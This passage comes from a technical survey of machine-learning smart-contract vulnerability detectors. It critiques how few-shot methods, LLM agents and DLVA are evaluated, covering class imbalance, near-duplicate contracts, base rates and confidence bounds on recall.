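*Robust Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection via Contrastive Learning-Enhanced Granular-ball Training* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses something close to prototypes. The system groups similar contracts and replaces each group with its centre and a single label, which is meant to correct wrong labels. With 40% of the labels wrong, its average F1 was 76.6% on reentrancy, timestamp dependence and integer overflow. The correction depends on most labels in a group being right, so three wrong labels can defeat it in a group of five.

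### Adding a class to a trained network

In *ESCORT*, Lutz, Sendner and colleagues (2021) describe an early method for adding new bug classes to a trained contract detector. Their network has a shared extractor that turns bytecode into a vector and a separate branch for each class that turns the vector into a score. They trained it on six classes, then froze its weights and trained two new branches, one for transaction order dependence and one for assert violation, a programming error that leaves a contract stuck in an error state. Freezing keeps the scores for the old classes unchanged and leaves only 33,282 weights to train.

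The new branches had F1 scores of 0.92 and 0.93. The two classes were new to the network, but Lutz and colleagues selected at least 15,000 contracts for every class, including these. They also describe the transfer data as "considerably smaller" than the original training data. A network they trained from scratch on the two classes had an average F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.93 for the transferred one. Transfer cut training from 4 hours 46 minutes to 2 hours 43 minutes, which was one of their aims, but the experiment does not show that it reduces the number of labels needed.

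The labels came from three analysis tools, so the scores measure agreement with those tools. Tool labelling also explains how the dataset could include two self-destruct classes with at least 15,000 contracts each, when the thirteen sets that di Angelo and Salzer merged had seven such cases in total.

Each new branch has more than 16,000 weights, so with only ten example contracts it could memorise them. A branch is also limited to the information the extractor passes on. To shorten the input, Lutz and colleagues delete the values that accompany the instructions, so no branch could learn a bug that depends on a hard-coded number or address, however many examples it had.

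### Learning a starting point

Meta-learning trains a network to adapt quickly. The usual version has two loops. The inner loop starts from shared weights and takes a few training steps on a few examples of one bug class. The outer loop measures the resulting loss on other examples of that class and adjusts the shared starting weights to reduce it. Training repeats both loops over many classes. For a new class, the network starts from the learned weights and takes the same few steps on that class's examples.

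A network with a single weight w shows why meta-learning helps when a new class resembles the practice classes and can hurt when it doesn't. Suppose the loss for a class is (w − t)², where t is the best weight for that class, and one training step moves w halfway to t. If the practice classes have t = 4 and t = 6, the best starting point is 5. For a new class with t = 7, one step from 5 reaches 6, while one step from 0 reaches only 3.5. But for a new class with t = −10, one step from 5 reaches −2.5, while one step from 0 reaches −5, which is closer to t.

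Meta-learning also needs many practice classes, and few smart-contract bug classes have enough labelled examples. *A Vulnerability Detection Method for Smart Contracts Based on Dynamic Meta Optimizer* (He, Gong and Chan, 2025) reports accuracies of 94.4% for reentrancy, 93.4% for timestamp dependence and 94.3% for integer overflow. These are three of the best-covered bugs in the field, so the results are evidence about learning several common classes together rather than learning a rare one.

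### Training on safe code only

Safe contracts are plentiful, so a developer can instead train a model on safe code and flag whatever looks different. Guan and Law (2025), in *A One-class variational autoencoder for smart contract vulnerability detection*, cut contracts into chunks of 512 tokens (short pieces of text), encoded them with CodeBERT and trained an autoencoder on 5,000 safe chunks. An autoencoder compresses its input, here to 64 numbers, and rebuilds the input from them. Because this one was trained only on safe code, it should rebuild safe code well and unfamiliar code badly. The detector flags a chunk if the average error in rebuilding it is above a threshold.

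Guan and Law trained their detector without buggy code but used buggy code to choose the threshold. They picked the value with the best F1 on 2,000 safe chunks and 4,136 vulnerable ones. They point out that this value is 1.7 standard deviations above the mean error for safe code, so a user could set it from safe code alone.

Their detector had an F1 of 88.9% on the test set, slightly better than five models trained on labelled bugs. But 4,200 of the 4,860 test chunks were vulnerable, so flagging every chunk would have given an F1 of 92.7%. The published scores imply that the detector flagged about 205 of the 660 safe chunks, a false positive rate of 31%. If the errors for safe code followed a bell curve, a threshold 1.7 standard deviations above the mean would flag only about 4% of it. The safe test chunks came from a different collection than most of the chunks used to set the threshold,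 and the autoencoder evidently produced large errors on many of them too.

The choice of collections also undermines the test. All the safe test chunks came from one collection and all the vulnerable ones from SolidiFI, the dataset of inserted bugs, so a detector could score well just by telling the two collections apart.

One of the five comparison models, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), was trained on the same safe chunks plus about fifty vulnerable ones. It had a lower F1, 80.5%, but flagged only about 27 safe chunks, or 4%. Suppose a user scans 10,000 chunks, of which 100 are vulnerable. At these rates, the autoencoder would find 84 of the vulnerable chunks with about 3,100 false alarms, and the random forest would find 68 with about 400. Many users would prefer the random forest, so even fifty labelled examples can be worth using.

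A one-class detector also cannot identify the type of bug. Guan and Law do not break down recall by bug class, so readers cannot tell from their results whether the detector finds the rare ones.

### Moving a known bug to another language

Vyper is a less common language for Ethereum contracts, and few of its bugs have been labelled. *Zero-Shot Vulnerability Detection in Low-Resource Smart Contracts Through Solidity-Only Training* (Hu, Zeng and Luo, 2026) presents Sol2Vy, which detects bugs in Vyper after training on labelled Solidity. Slither first translates both languages into the same simplified instructions. An encoder, which turns the code into vectors, then trains on 1,842 Solidity and 1,193 Vyper contracts without labels, using a loss that measures the distance between the two languages' vectors as groups. Before this training, a simple classifier could identify a contract's language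 from its vector 94% of the time. Afterwards it was right 52% of the time, close to guessing.

Hu and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a small classifier for each bug on labelled Solidity contracts. Freezing mattered a great deal. When they let the encoder keep changing during this stage, the false positive rate for reentrancy on Vyper rose from 11% to 48%. They also tried adding between 4 and 20 labelled Vyper contracts, half of them buggy and half safe:

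| Vyper contracts added | Reentrancy: recall | Reentrancy: false positive rate | Weak randomness: recall | Weak randomness: false positive rate | Unchecked transfer: recall | Unchecked transfer: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 11% | 85% | 10% | 83% | 12% |
| 4 | 88% | 9% | 88% | 8% | 87% | 10% |
| 8 | 90% | 8% | 89% | 7% | 89% | 9% |
| 12 | 92% | 8% | 91% | 6% | 94% | 8% |
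| 16 | 93% | 8% | 91% | 7% | 92% | 7% |
| 20 | 92% | 8% | 92% | 7% | 92% | 7% |

Most of the gain comes from the first twelve contracts. Each figure is an average over three random choices of added contracts. The starting figures are somewhat uncertain, because another table in the paper lists a false positive rate of 13% for reentrancy with no Vyper contracts added.

The mix of added contracts had a large effect. Adding four buggy contracts and no safe ones raised the false positive rate for reentrancy from 11% to 27%. This is surprising, because the classifier also trained on about 1,600 Solidity contracts, and four more should hardly change the average loss. Hu and colleagues don't mention giving the Vyper contracts extra weight. But they stopped training as soon as the loss fell below 0.5 (guessing gives a loss of 0.69), so the classifier may not have converged.

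Sol2Vy reduces the need for labelled Vyper contracts. A version of the classifier trained directly on Vyper, with about 190 buggy contracts for reentrancy, had a recall of only 69% and a false positive rate of 24%. But the bugs were already well known in Solidity, which supplied 600 to 650 positive training cases for each. Hu and colleagues also tested whether examples of one bug help detect another. Adding eight Vyper contracts for reentrancy raised the AUC (the chance that the detector ranks a random buggy contract above a random safe one) by 0.05 for reentrancy, but by only 0.01 for the other two bugs. Sol2Vy would therefore help little with a bug class that is rare in every language.

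### Rules that a language model writes and revises

The methods so far store what they learn in a network's weights or vectors. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Over Parameters*, store it in a written rule. Their system, EvoVuln, uses two OpenAI models, the larger GPT-5.2 to write the rule and the cheaper GPT-5-nano to apply it:

1. GPT-5.2 writes a first rule for the bug class from its general knowledge.
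2. It looks for weaknesses in the rule and writes artificial contracts that the rule should miss or wrongly flag. If the rule fails on them, it revises the rule.
3. GPT-5-nano applies the rule to five vulnerable and five safe real contracts. A short program decides which questions to ask about which function, and the model only answers yes or no.
4. For each wrong verdict, GPT-5.2 reads the log of questions and answers, looks for the step that went wrong and rewrites the rule. If the rule missed a bug, it also reads a report on the real attack.
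5. The system keeps the new rule only if it makes fewer errors on the contracts that the old rule got wrong. Steps 3 to 5 run up to five times.

A simplified rule for price manipulation flags code that calculates a price from a current balance and does not average prices over time.

The check in step 5 can miss a revision that makes the rule worse, although Sun and colleagues call it a guarantee against this. The check does not re-run the contracts that the old rule got right, so the revised rule can get those wrong, and after the last round nothing would catch the error.

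Sun and colleagues give two reasons why ten contracts are enough. First, the model was already trained on a great deal of text about code and security, so the examples only have to adjust general knowledge to real contracts. Second, a failed case comes with a full log, whereas a conventional network would receive only the signal that its answer was wrong. They compare this to a programmer, who can often fix a fault from one failing test if the log shows where the program went wrong.

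Both reasons are plausible, but they limit what the result means. If the model already learned about the bug in pretraining, the class is rare in the dataset but not new to the model. Sun and colleagues accept that EvoVuln cannot detect entirely undocumented bugs without examples. The attack reports also add far more information than ten labels would, and they don't exist for bugs that nobody has exploited.

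Sun and colleagues' experiments don't show how much the ten contracts contribute. EvoVuln had a macro-F1 of 71%, which fell to 46% when they used the first rule without revision. But that comparison removes both the artificial and the real contracts, so either could explain the gain. The researchers also didn't try other numbers of examples.

There is better evidence that the written rule matters. When Sun and colleagues gave the finished rules unchanged to two other models, the models' macro-F1 scores were 66% and 67%, compared with 52% for GPT-5.2 with no rule. Writing the rules for all five classes cost about $50.

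### How scarce the examples were

This table gives the number of positive cases behind each result, where the papers state it or it follows from how they split the data:

| Method | Classes | Positives per class for training | Positives per class for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lutz and colleagues, new branches | Transaction order dependence, assert violation | About 12,000 or more | About 3,000 or more |
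| Wu and colleagues, contrastive learning | 40 flaws in ordinary software | 5 to about 16,000 | 1 to about 1,800 in each round |
| Guan and Law, one-class | All bugs together | None, but 4,136 chunks to set the threshold | 4,200 chunks |
| Hu and colleagues, new language | Reentrancy, weak randomness, unchecked transfer | 600 to 650 in Solidity, up to 10 in Vyper | About 220 to 300 in Vyper |
| Sun and colleagues, written rules | Price manipulation, access control, insufficient validation, precision issues, reentrancy | 5 | 6 to 42 |

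Only EvoVuln learned contract bugs from a handful of positive cases per class. Wang and colleagues tested on reentrancy, timestamp dependence and integer overflow, as did He and colleagues. Each of these classes has between 312 and 1,218 contracts in the dataset of Hossain and colleagues. There is therefore little or no evidence of how well most methods proposed for scarce or unreliable labels work on rare contract bugs.

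Testing on a common class lets a researcher hide all but five labels from the detector and still have hundreds of positive cases for the test, which a rare class can never provide. Hu and colleagues did roughly this with Vyper, although about a third of their buggy Vyper contracts contained bugs they had inserted themselves. The result carries over to a rare class only if that class is about as easy to recognise as the common one. Common classes also appear more often in the training data of encoders and language models, so hiding labels does not fully reproduce rarity.

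### Language models and agents with no examples

A language model can also search for a bug from its name alone. Iuliano, De Vito and Di Nucci (2026), in *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection*, repeated the experiment of Chen and colleagues on SmartBugs Curated. They used the same version of GPT-4, a model from 2023, and ran it five times on all 142 contracts. They also tried several smaller models, including Qwen 3.5 with 35 billion parameters. The contract counts below are those that Ferreira and colleagues published for the collection:

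| Bug class | Contracts | GPT-4 recall | GPT-4 precision | GPT-4 F1 | Standard deviation of GPT-4 F1 | Qwen 3.5 recall | Qwen 3.5 F1 | Standard deviation of Qwen 3.5 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked low-level calls | 53 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Reentrancy | 31 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Access control | 17 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
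| Arithmetic | 14 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Bad randomness | 8 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| Denial of service | 6 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Time manipulation | 5 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Front running | 4 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Short addresses | 1 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

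GPT-4's recall for short addresses is 0.80 because the class has only one contract, which the model flagged in four of the five runs. Its recall for front running is 0.50, down from the 0.70 that Chen and colleagues had reported with the same model and prompts. That class has four contracts, so over five runs the drop amounts to four answers out of twenty.

A score can be unreliable even when its standard deviation is low. GPT-4 found all six denial-of-service contracts in every run, so its score hardly varied, but it might have scored differently on another six. The standard deviation measures only how much the model's answers change across repeated runs on the same contracts. Those answers can also be inconsistent. When Chen and colleagues asked the model about fifty of the contracts five times each, it gave fully consistent answers for only 29.

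The low precision for rare classes is only partly due to the small number of positive cases. For denial of service, for example, GPT-4 flagged 62% of the contracts that did not have the bug. Not all the models had high recall, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with 16 billion parameters, had a macro recall of 0.29. Iuliano and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, so their results are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

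Sun and colleagues compared EvoVuln with two more recent systems, Claude Code running Opus 4.8 and Codex running GPT-5.5. These are coding agents, language models that can inspect code over many steps. Sun and colleagues told them which five bug classes to look for and gave them no examples. Each class had the same 45 safe contracts for comparison. These counts follow from the percentages in the paper:

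| Bug class | Test positives | EvoVuln: found | EvoVuln: false alarms | Claude Code: found | Claude Code: false alarms | Codex: found | Codex: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price manipulation | 42 | 37 | 8 | 27 | 0 | 21 | 0 |
| Insufficient validation | 36 | 28 | 13 | 27 | 18 | 26 | 29 |
| Access control | 28 | 26 | 20 | 22 | 15 | 16 | 3 |
| Reentrancy | 22 | 17 | 4 | 13 | 2 | 13 | 0 |
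| Precision issues | 6 | 4 | 6 | 0 | unknown | 1 | 4 |

Precision issues are rounding errors that an attacker can exploit. This class has only six test contracts but accounts for more than half of EvoVuln's lead over Claude Code. The macro-F1 over all five classes is 71% for EvoVuln and 57% for both Claude Code and Codex. Without precision issues, it is 77% for EvoVuln, 71% for Claude Code and about 67% for Codex.

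All the buggy contracts came from a public list of attacks, so the models may have read about some of them in training. Sun and colleagues reply that GPT-5.2 missed many of the bugs when it had no rule, which suggests that it had not simply memorised them. This is some evidence against memorisation, but a model could still recognise a known attack once a rule directs it to the right function. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, though, so the counts probably understate what agents can find now.

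The number of labelled contracts in research datasets seems to matter much less for these agents than for a conventional detector. The agents found similar shares of the price manipulation bugs, which have no class of their own in DASP or SWC, and the reentrancy bugs, which researchers have studied for a decade. They did badly on precision issues. A rule based on five examples seemed to help there, but a difference of three or four contracts is weak evidence.

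If an agent needs no training examples, developers can keep all their labelled contracts for testing. That helps with delegatecall, which has 33 positive cases in di Angelo and Salzer's merged collection. Unprotected self-destruct has seven, so using five to revise a rule would leave two for testing.

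## How a high overall score hides a weak class

A detector that finds every test case of a rare bug can still be wrong nine times out of ten when it raises an alarm, and its overall accuracy may not reveal this. *Smart Learning to Find Dumb Contracts* (Abdelaziz and Hobor, 2023) reports an overall accuracy of 92.7% for its detector, DLVA. DLVA is no longer a leading system, but it is a good case to study because the paper gives full counts for every bug class, so the overall figure can be broken down by class.

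### How DLVA works

About two thirds of the distinct contracts that Abdelaziz and Hobor downloaded had no public source code, so they built DLVA to read bytecode. It cuts the bytecode into blocks of instructions that always run together and turns each block into a vector. A neural network then combines these vectors into one vector for the whole contract, taking into account which blocks can run after which. If the contract's vector is very close to that of a training contract, the Sibling Detector copies that contract's label. Otherwise a second network, the Core Classifier, assigns the label. Each bug class has its own pair of networks.

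DLVA learned to predict from bytecode the labels that Slither had assigned from source code. Its recall therefore measures agreement with a tool, as do the scores of Lutz and colleagues' network. Slither is also inconsistent. When Abdelaziz and Hobor ran it again on the larger contracts, 1,500 labels changed.

They also argue that DLVA sometimes corrects Slither, but the evidence is weak. They examined 71 pairs of almost identical contracts in which Slither had given the two contracts opposite labels. The Core Classifier gave both contracts in each pair the same verdict and was right for 39 pairs, compared with about 35 expected from a coin toss.

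### Five rare classes

Abdelaziz and Hobor trained separate networks for small contracts, those with fewer than 750 instructions. They had 7,017 of these and kept 1,381 for testing. Five of the 21 bug classes had fewer than fifty labelled positives:

| Bug class | Labelled positives | Test positives found | False alarms | Precision | DLVA's accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
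| Unprotected self-destruct | 49 | 9 of 9 | 143 | 6% | 89.6% | 99.3% |
| Assembly code in a read-only function | 49 | 5 of 5 | 11 | 31% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| Reentrancy | 39 | 6 of 6 | 56 | 10% | 95.9% | 99.6% |
| Dangerous delegatecall | 37 | 5 of 5 | 25 | 17% | 98.2% | 99.6% |
| Reused name of a built-in function or variable | 35 | 7 of 7 | 11 | 39% | 99.2% | 99.5% |

DLVA found all 32 positives, but each class had only five to nine, so its true recall could be much lower. It also raised 246 false alarms. For reentrancy, it flagged 62 contracts, and Slither had reported the bug in only six of them.

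In all five classes, a program that always answers "safe" would have been more accurate than DLVA. This happens whenever DLVA has more false alarms than hits, as it did in 12 of the 21 classes. Both programs are wrong about the bugs that DLVA misses. DLVA's only other errors are its false alarms, and the always-safe program's only other errors are the bugs that DLVA finds.

DLVA's accuracy averaged 97.6% over all 21 classes, compared with 96.8% for a program that always answers "safe". This small lead depends on one class, ignored return values, which has 484 positive examples in the test set. Without that class, the always-safe program would average 98.4% and DLVA 97.5%.

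DLVA can still be useful. Someone looking for reentrancy would much rather read 62 contracts than 1,381, and a missed bug can do far more harm than a false alarm. Abdelaziz and Hobor themselves warn against relying on accuracy alone and also report recall and false positive rates. Guo and colleagues call accuracy the least suitable metric for finding vulnerable code. But the DLVA paper does not report precision, the measure on which the rare classes do poorly.

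### How the 92.7% came about

The headline score is the unweighted average of 87.7% for large contracts and 97.6% for small ones, although the test had 22,634 large contracts and only 1,381 small ones. Weighting by the number of contracts would give 88.3%.

The two figures also measure different things. The paper's appendix defines accuracy as the share of all answers that are right, but only the table for small contracts uses this definition. In one table for large contracts, DLVA found 14 of 16 self-destruct bugs and raised no false alarms among 12,581 safe contracts. That is two mistakes in 12,597 answers, an accuracy of 99.98%, but the table gives 93.8%. This is the average of the recall (87.5%) and the share of safe contracts that DLVA passed (100%), which is usually called balanced accuracy.

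Balanced accuracy is the better choice for rare bugs, because always answering "safe" scores only 50%. Mixing the two measures makes the headline hard to interpret, since no single baseline fits both halves. These are the results under each definition, calculated from the published counts except for the DLVA figure in the last row:

| Definition of accuracy | DLVA | Always answering "safe" |
|---|---|---|
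| Balanced for all contracts | 92.7% | 50.0% |
| Plain for all contracts | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| As published, balanced for large and plain for small | 92.7% | 73.4% |

The first and last rows agree by coincidence. The 87.7% for large contracts seems to contain an error that lowers DLVA's score. It combines a score of 97.4% on contracts that resemble a training contract with 80.0% on the rest. The first group made up 55.7% of the test contracts, but the published figure is correct only if that group has a weight of 44.3%. Calculating the score from the counts gives 88.8%.

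So the mixed definitions did not inflate the headline score. But by the definition in the paper's appendix, DLVA would have scored lower than a program that never reports a bug.

### Classes that dropped out of the average

Slither had 74 detectors, each for one kind of problem. Abdelaziz and Hobor kept the 29 that had at least 200 positives, because a network needs a reasonable number of examples. For small contracts they lowered the minimum to 30, which left 21 of the 29. One of the eight classes they dropped, with 19 positives among the small contracts, was the misuse of `tx.origin` (the account that started a transaction) to check who is calling.

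A class that scores zero lowers the average only if it is included, so the cut-off for including a class can change the result without any change in the detector. Among the small contracts, only four of the 21 classes had the 200 positives required by the stricter minimum. Applying that minimum to the small contracts too would have raised their average accuracy from 97.6% to 98.2%, and the 143 false alarms for self-destruct would have gone unreported.

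Leaving the other 45 detectors out of training was reasonable, and some of them check code quality, not security. But the 92.7% is an average over the classes with the most labels, and users may wrongly assume it applies to the other classes.

Comparisons between tools can have the same gap. Abdelaziz, Alsaghir and Ali (2026), in *Where Do Smart Contract Security Analyzers Fall Short?*, tested six tools, including DLVA, on three bug types. They left out price manipulation and similar attacks, partly because few tools look for them and detection rates would have been close to zero, which they argue would prevent a meaningful comparison. But for a user, those near-zero rates would be one of the most useful results. They also cite an earlier study of 127 costly attacks, 75% of which the tested tools could not detect.

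### Near-copies of training contracts

Programmers copy a lot of contract code. Abdelaziz and Hobor downloaded 51.9 million contracts and removed the 99.3% that were redundant copies. Near-copies remained, and 12,597 of the 22,634 large test contracts were close enough to a training contract for the Sibling Detector to judge them. DLVA had a balanced accuracy of 97.4% and a false positive rate of 0.1% on these contracts, compared with 80.0% and 21.4% on the other 10,037.

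For three familiar bugs, the counts are:

| Bug class | Close to a training contract: found | Close to a training contract: false alarms | Other contracts: found | Other contracts: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reentrancy | 290 of 307 | 11 | 413 of 494 | 2,366 |
| Dangerous delegatecall | 219 of 226 | 2 | 57 of 69 | 2,085 |
| Unprotected self-destruct | 14 of 16 | 0 | 62 of 68 | 1,063 |

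For delegatecall, precision was 99% on contracts close to a training contract and 3% on the others. Such near-copies made up about three quarters of the delegatecall positives but only a fifth of the self-destruct positives.

Some of the gap may be due to the method, because the Sibling Detector judged one group and the Core Classifier the other. The Core Classifier on its own had a balanced accuracy of 86.0% on the whole test set, which suggests that near-copies are easier for it too. But the network or threshold evidently changed between the two runs, because for delegatecall the Core Classifier raised 1,148 false alarms on the whole set and 2,085 on the harder part alone.

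Copied code is common on Ethereum, so matching a contract to a near-copy with a known label is legitimate and useful. But a programmer with original code should expect something closer to the 80%.

Near-copies also affect a second test, in which Abdelaziz and Hobor inserted bugs into 553 sound contracts. They had only 40 to 45 code snippets for each bug type and inserted one of each type into every contract, so most of the snippets in the test set must also have been in the training set. After they retrained DLVA on this data for overflow and timestamp dependence, it missed two of 222 bugs and raised no false alarms.

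Removing exact copies, as many researchers do, only partly solves the problem, because near-duplicates remain. *SCDBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that turn bytecode back into source code, started from 772,736 contracts with no exact copies and grouped them by structure, ignoring details such as constants and names. This produced 333,062 groups of near-duplicates, and the benchmark includes at most one contract from each. Most smart-contract datasets overlook such clones, according to *Identifying and Characterizing Semantic Clones of Solidity Functions* (2026).

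Ordinary software has the same problem. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025) removed duplicates from seven vulnerability datasets, which left 100,745 of 304,726 pairs of flawed and fixed code. *R+R* (2025) shows how much duplicates can affect the scores of models that repair vulnerable code. When everything that also appeared in the test set was removed from the training set, the models' rate of perfect repairs fell to between 12% and 22% of its original level, partly because they had less training data. Removing the duplicates from the test set instead left the rate higher, but still at most a third of the original.

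### DLVA on contracts that people had checked

In the 2023 paper, DLVA did extremely well on one set of contracts with human labels. It missed one of 75 contracts with reentrancy and wrongly flagged four of 825 others. Three years later, Abdelaziz and colleagues collected 653 real contracts, checked each by hand and got a very different result. The counts follow from their percentages:

| Bug class | Tool | Buggy contracts found | Safe contracts flagged |
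|---|---|---|---|
| Reentrancy | DLVA | 2 of 95 | 11 of 90 |
| Reentrancy | Slither | 94 of 95 | 16 of 90 |
| Unprotected self-destruct | DLVA | 64 of 220 | 29 of 89 |
| Unprotected self-destruct | Slither | 112 of 220 | 23 of 89 |

For both bugs, DLVA was more likely to flag a safe contract than a buggy one.

The results table partly conceals this failure by reporting a weighted average as recall. DLVA's 43.8% "recall" for reentrancy averages the share of buggy contracts that it flagged (2%) and the share of safe contracts that it passed (88%), weighted by class size, which makes it the same as plain accuracy. Read as ordinary recall, 43.8% would mean that DLVA found about 42 of the 95 bugs. Another column of the table lists the share of bugs it missed, 97.9%.

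The cause is unclear. Abdelaziz and colleagues blame thresholds that make DLVA rarely flag anything, but such a detector should not flag 12% of the safe contracts. They also note that DLVA inherits Slither's biases. Those biases may partly explain the self-destruct result, where Slither missed about half the bugs, but not the reentrancy result, where it missed only one. Some of the contracts even came from datasets that the DLVA paper had used. The team may have run DLVA incorrectly, though Tamer Abdelaziz, the lead author of both papers, knew the tool well.

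A change in where the test cases come from can lower recall without much effect on accuracy. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) trained detectors for malicious Android apps on 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store and 1,000 malicious ones. When the malicious apps came from Chinese app stores, one detector had an accuracy of 99.4% and a recall of 96.4%. When they also came from Google's store, accuracy fell only to 98.0%, but recall fell to 84.6%. One of the detector's strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address of Google's store, so it had partly learned to recognise where an app came from.

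### What a balanced test conceals

Many test sets contain a far larger share of positives than real use would. The test of 653 contracts, for example, has more buggy contracts than safe ones. This mix affects precision, which can be corrected for it, but not recall or the false positive rate, because each of those is calculated from only one kind of contract.

Suppose a detector with recall r and false positive rate f reads N contracts, and a share b of them (the base rate) has the bug. There are bN buggy contracts, so it raises rbN correct alarms. There are (1 − b)N others, so it raises f(1 − b)N false alarms. In the ratio of correct alarms to all alarms, N cancels out:

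precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

For reentrancy in small contracts, DLVA's recall was 100%, its false positive rate was 56 out of 1,375 (4.1%), and the base rate was 6 out of 1,381 (0.43%). The formula gives 9.7%, the same as counting 6 correct alarms out of 62. With the same recall and false positive rate, other base rates would give:

| DLVA's rates | Half the contracts have the bug | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
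|---|---|---|---|
| Delegatecall, small contracts | 98% | 36% | 5% |
| Reentrancy, small contracts | 96% | 20% | 2% |
| Self-destruct, small contracts | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Published averages (recall 91.4%, false positive rate 7.2%) | 93% | 11% | 1% |

On a balanced test, the three bugs look almost equally easy to detect. But if one contract in 1,000 had a reentrancy bug, a user scanning 100,000 contracts would get 100 correct alarms and about 4,070 false ones. For half the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.1%, roughly 40 times lower than it was. One in 1,000 is a plausible rate for a rare bug. Going by Slither's labels, about one in 300 of the large contracts had an unprotected self-destruct, and the true rate may be lower because Slither reports some bugs that aren't there.

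*Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) recommends this kind of correction when researchers keep every rare case but only some of the common ones, and suggests plotting precision against the base rate. The point is old, as *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) acknowledges, but researchers still overlook it. When Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences, more than half relied at least partly on unsuitable performance measures. They also surveyed the papers' authors, and 77% of those who replied agreed that security papers often neglect the base rate.

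The correction works only if recall and the false positive rate stay the same in use, and the false positive rate depends heavily on which safe contracts are in the test. In one reentrancy test, Abdelaziz and Hobor used 420 small contracts that both Slither and another tool, Mythril, had classified as safe. DLVA raised no false alarms on these, but it had raised 56 on the full set of 1,381 contracts they came from, so the others were evidently much harder. With a false positive rate of zero, the formula gives a precision of 100% at any base rate, which would be badly wrong for the full set.

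### When an overall score is useful

A good defence of overall scores is that their main purpose is to rank methods. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes how image-recognition models ranked in nearly the same order across datasets even though their accuracies changed a great deal. *Position* (2025) draws the same conclusion from tests on rebuilt versions of two famous image datasets. If only the order matters, a distorted score does little harm as long as it is distorted equally for every method. Balanced tests can be useful for the same reason. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) recommends them for like-for-like comparisons, but warns that their precision figures will be wrong wherever positives are rare.

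Abdelaziz and Hobor compared DLVA's Core Classifier with ten standard machine-learning methods on the harder large contracts. Its average balanced accuracy was 80.0%, while the ten averaged 68.7%. The Core Classifier also came first in all 29 classes, so its lead on average held in each class.

The ranking of methods is less reliable when they have different strengths. The order of BreachT5's two component models depended on whether the average was micro or macro. In the test by Abdelaziz and colleagues, the tool ConFuzzius had the best F1 for reentrancy and missed only 2% of those bugs, but it missed 67% of the self-destruct bugs, so an overall ranking would be a poor guide for someone worried about self-destruct.

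Rankings can also change with the test. In the 2023 comparison, DLVA came first among ten tools with an average accuracy of 99.7%, and Slither came second with 97.2%. On the hand-checked contracts, Slither was far ahead of DLVA on both bugs for which the two were compared. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes two cybersecurity benchmarks in which language models rate the severity of vulnerabilities. The same ten models ranked differently on the two benchmarks, some by as many as five places. The rank correlation was 0.29, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

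*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) reports that, on benchmarks of harmful behaviour, the most and least safe models mostly kept their ranks, while one model in the middle ranged over nine ranks. The models in the middle are often the ones that a buyer most needs to tell apart. The essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems also accepts that a benchmark's ranking can be unstable when it combines many different tasks, and that adding a few weak models can even change the order of the best ones. An average over 29 bug classes also combines many different tasks, so its ranking may be unstable too.

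Even a stable ranking doesn't show whether the best detector is good enough. The Core Classifier beat all ten competitors on delegatecall, but 97% of its alarms for that class were false.

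## What a test with five or fifty positive cases can show

DLVA found all five delegatecall bugs in its test of small contracts, so its recall on those contracts was 100%, but users need to know its recall on other contracts. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all the similar questions the set could have contained. With only five cases, these two accuracies can differ greatly.

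### When the detector misses nothing

Suppose a detector's true recall is r and the n test positives are a random sample of the bugs that occur in use. The detector finds each one with probability r, so it finds all n with probability rⁿ. With five positives, a detector with 90% recall would find them all 59% of the time, one with 70% recall 17% of the time, and one with 50% recall 3% of the time. Finding all five is therefore good evidence against a recall of 50% but hardly any against 90%.

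The lower confidence bound is the recall at which a perfect score would have a probability of exactly 5%:

rⁿ = 0.05, so r = 0.05^(1/n)

At any lower recall, a perfect score would be even less likely. This is a one-sided bound at 95% confidence, so the method gives too high a figure in at most one test in twenty.

| Test positives, all found | Lower bound on recall | 1 − 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54.9% | 40% |
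| 10 | 74.1% | 70% |
| 20 | 86.1% | 85% |
| 50 | 94.2% | 94% |
| 100 | 97.0% | 97% |
| 300 | 99.0% | 99% |

The last column uses a shortcut called the rule of three, which works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The bound is therefore close to e^(−3/n), which is about 1 − 3/n when n is large. Doctors use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) notes.

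So DLVA's result on five cases shows only that its recall on delegatecall is above about 55%, though it may be much higher.

### How many cases a claim needs

Solving the same equation for n gives the number of test positives needed to show a given recall:

n = log(0.05) / log(r), rounded up

Each miss raises the number:

| Recall to be shown | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
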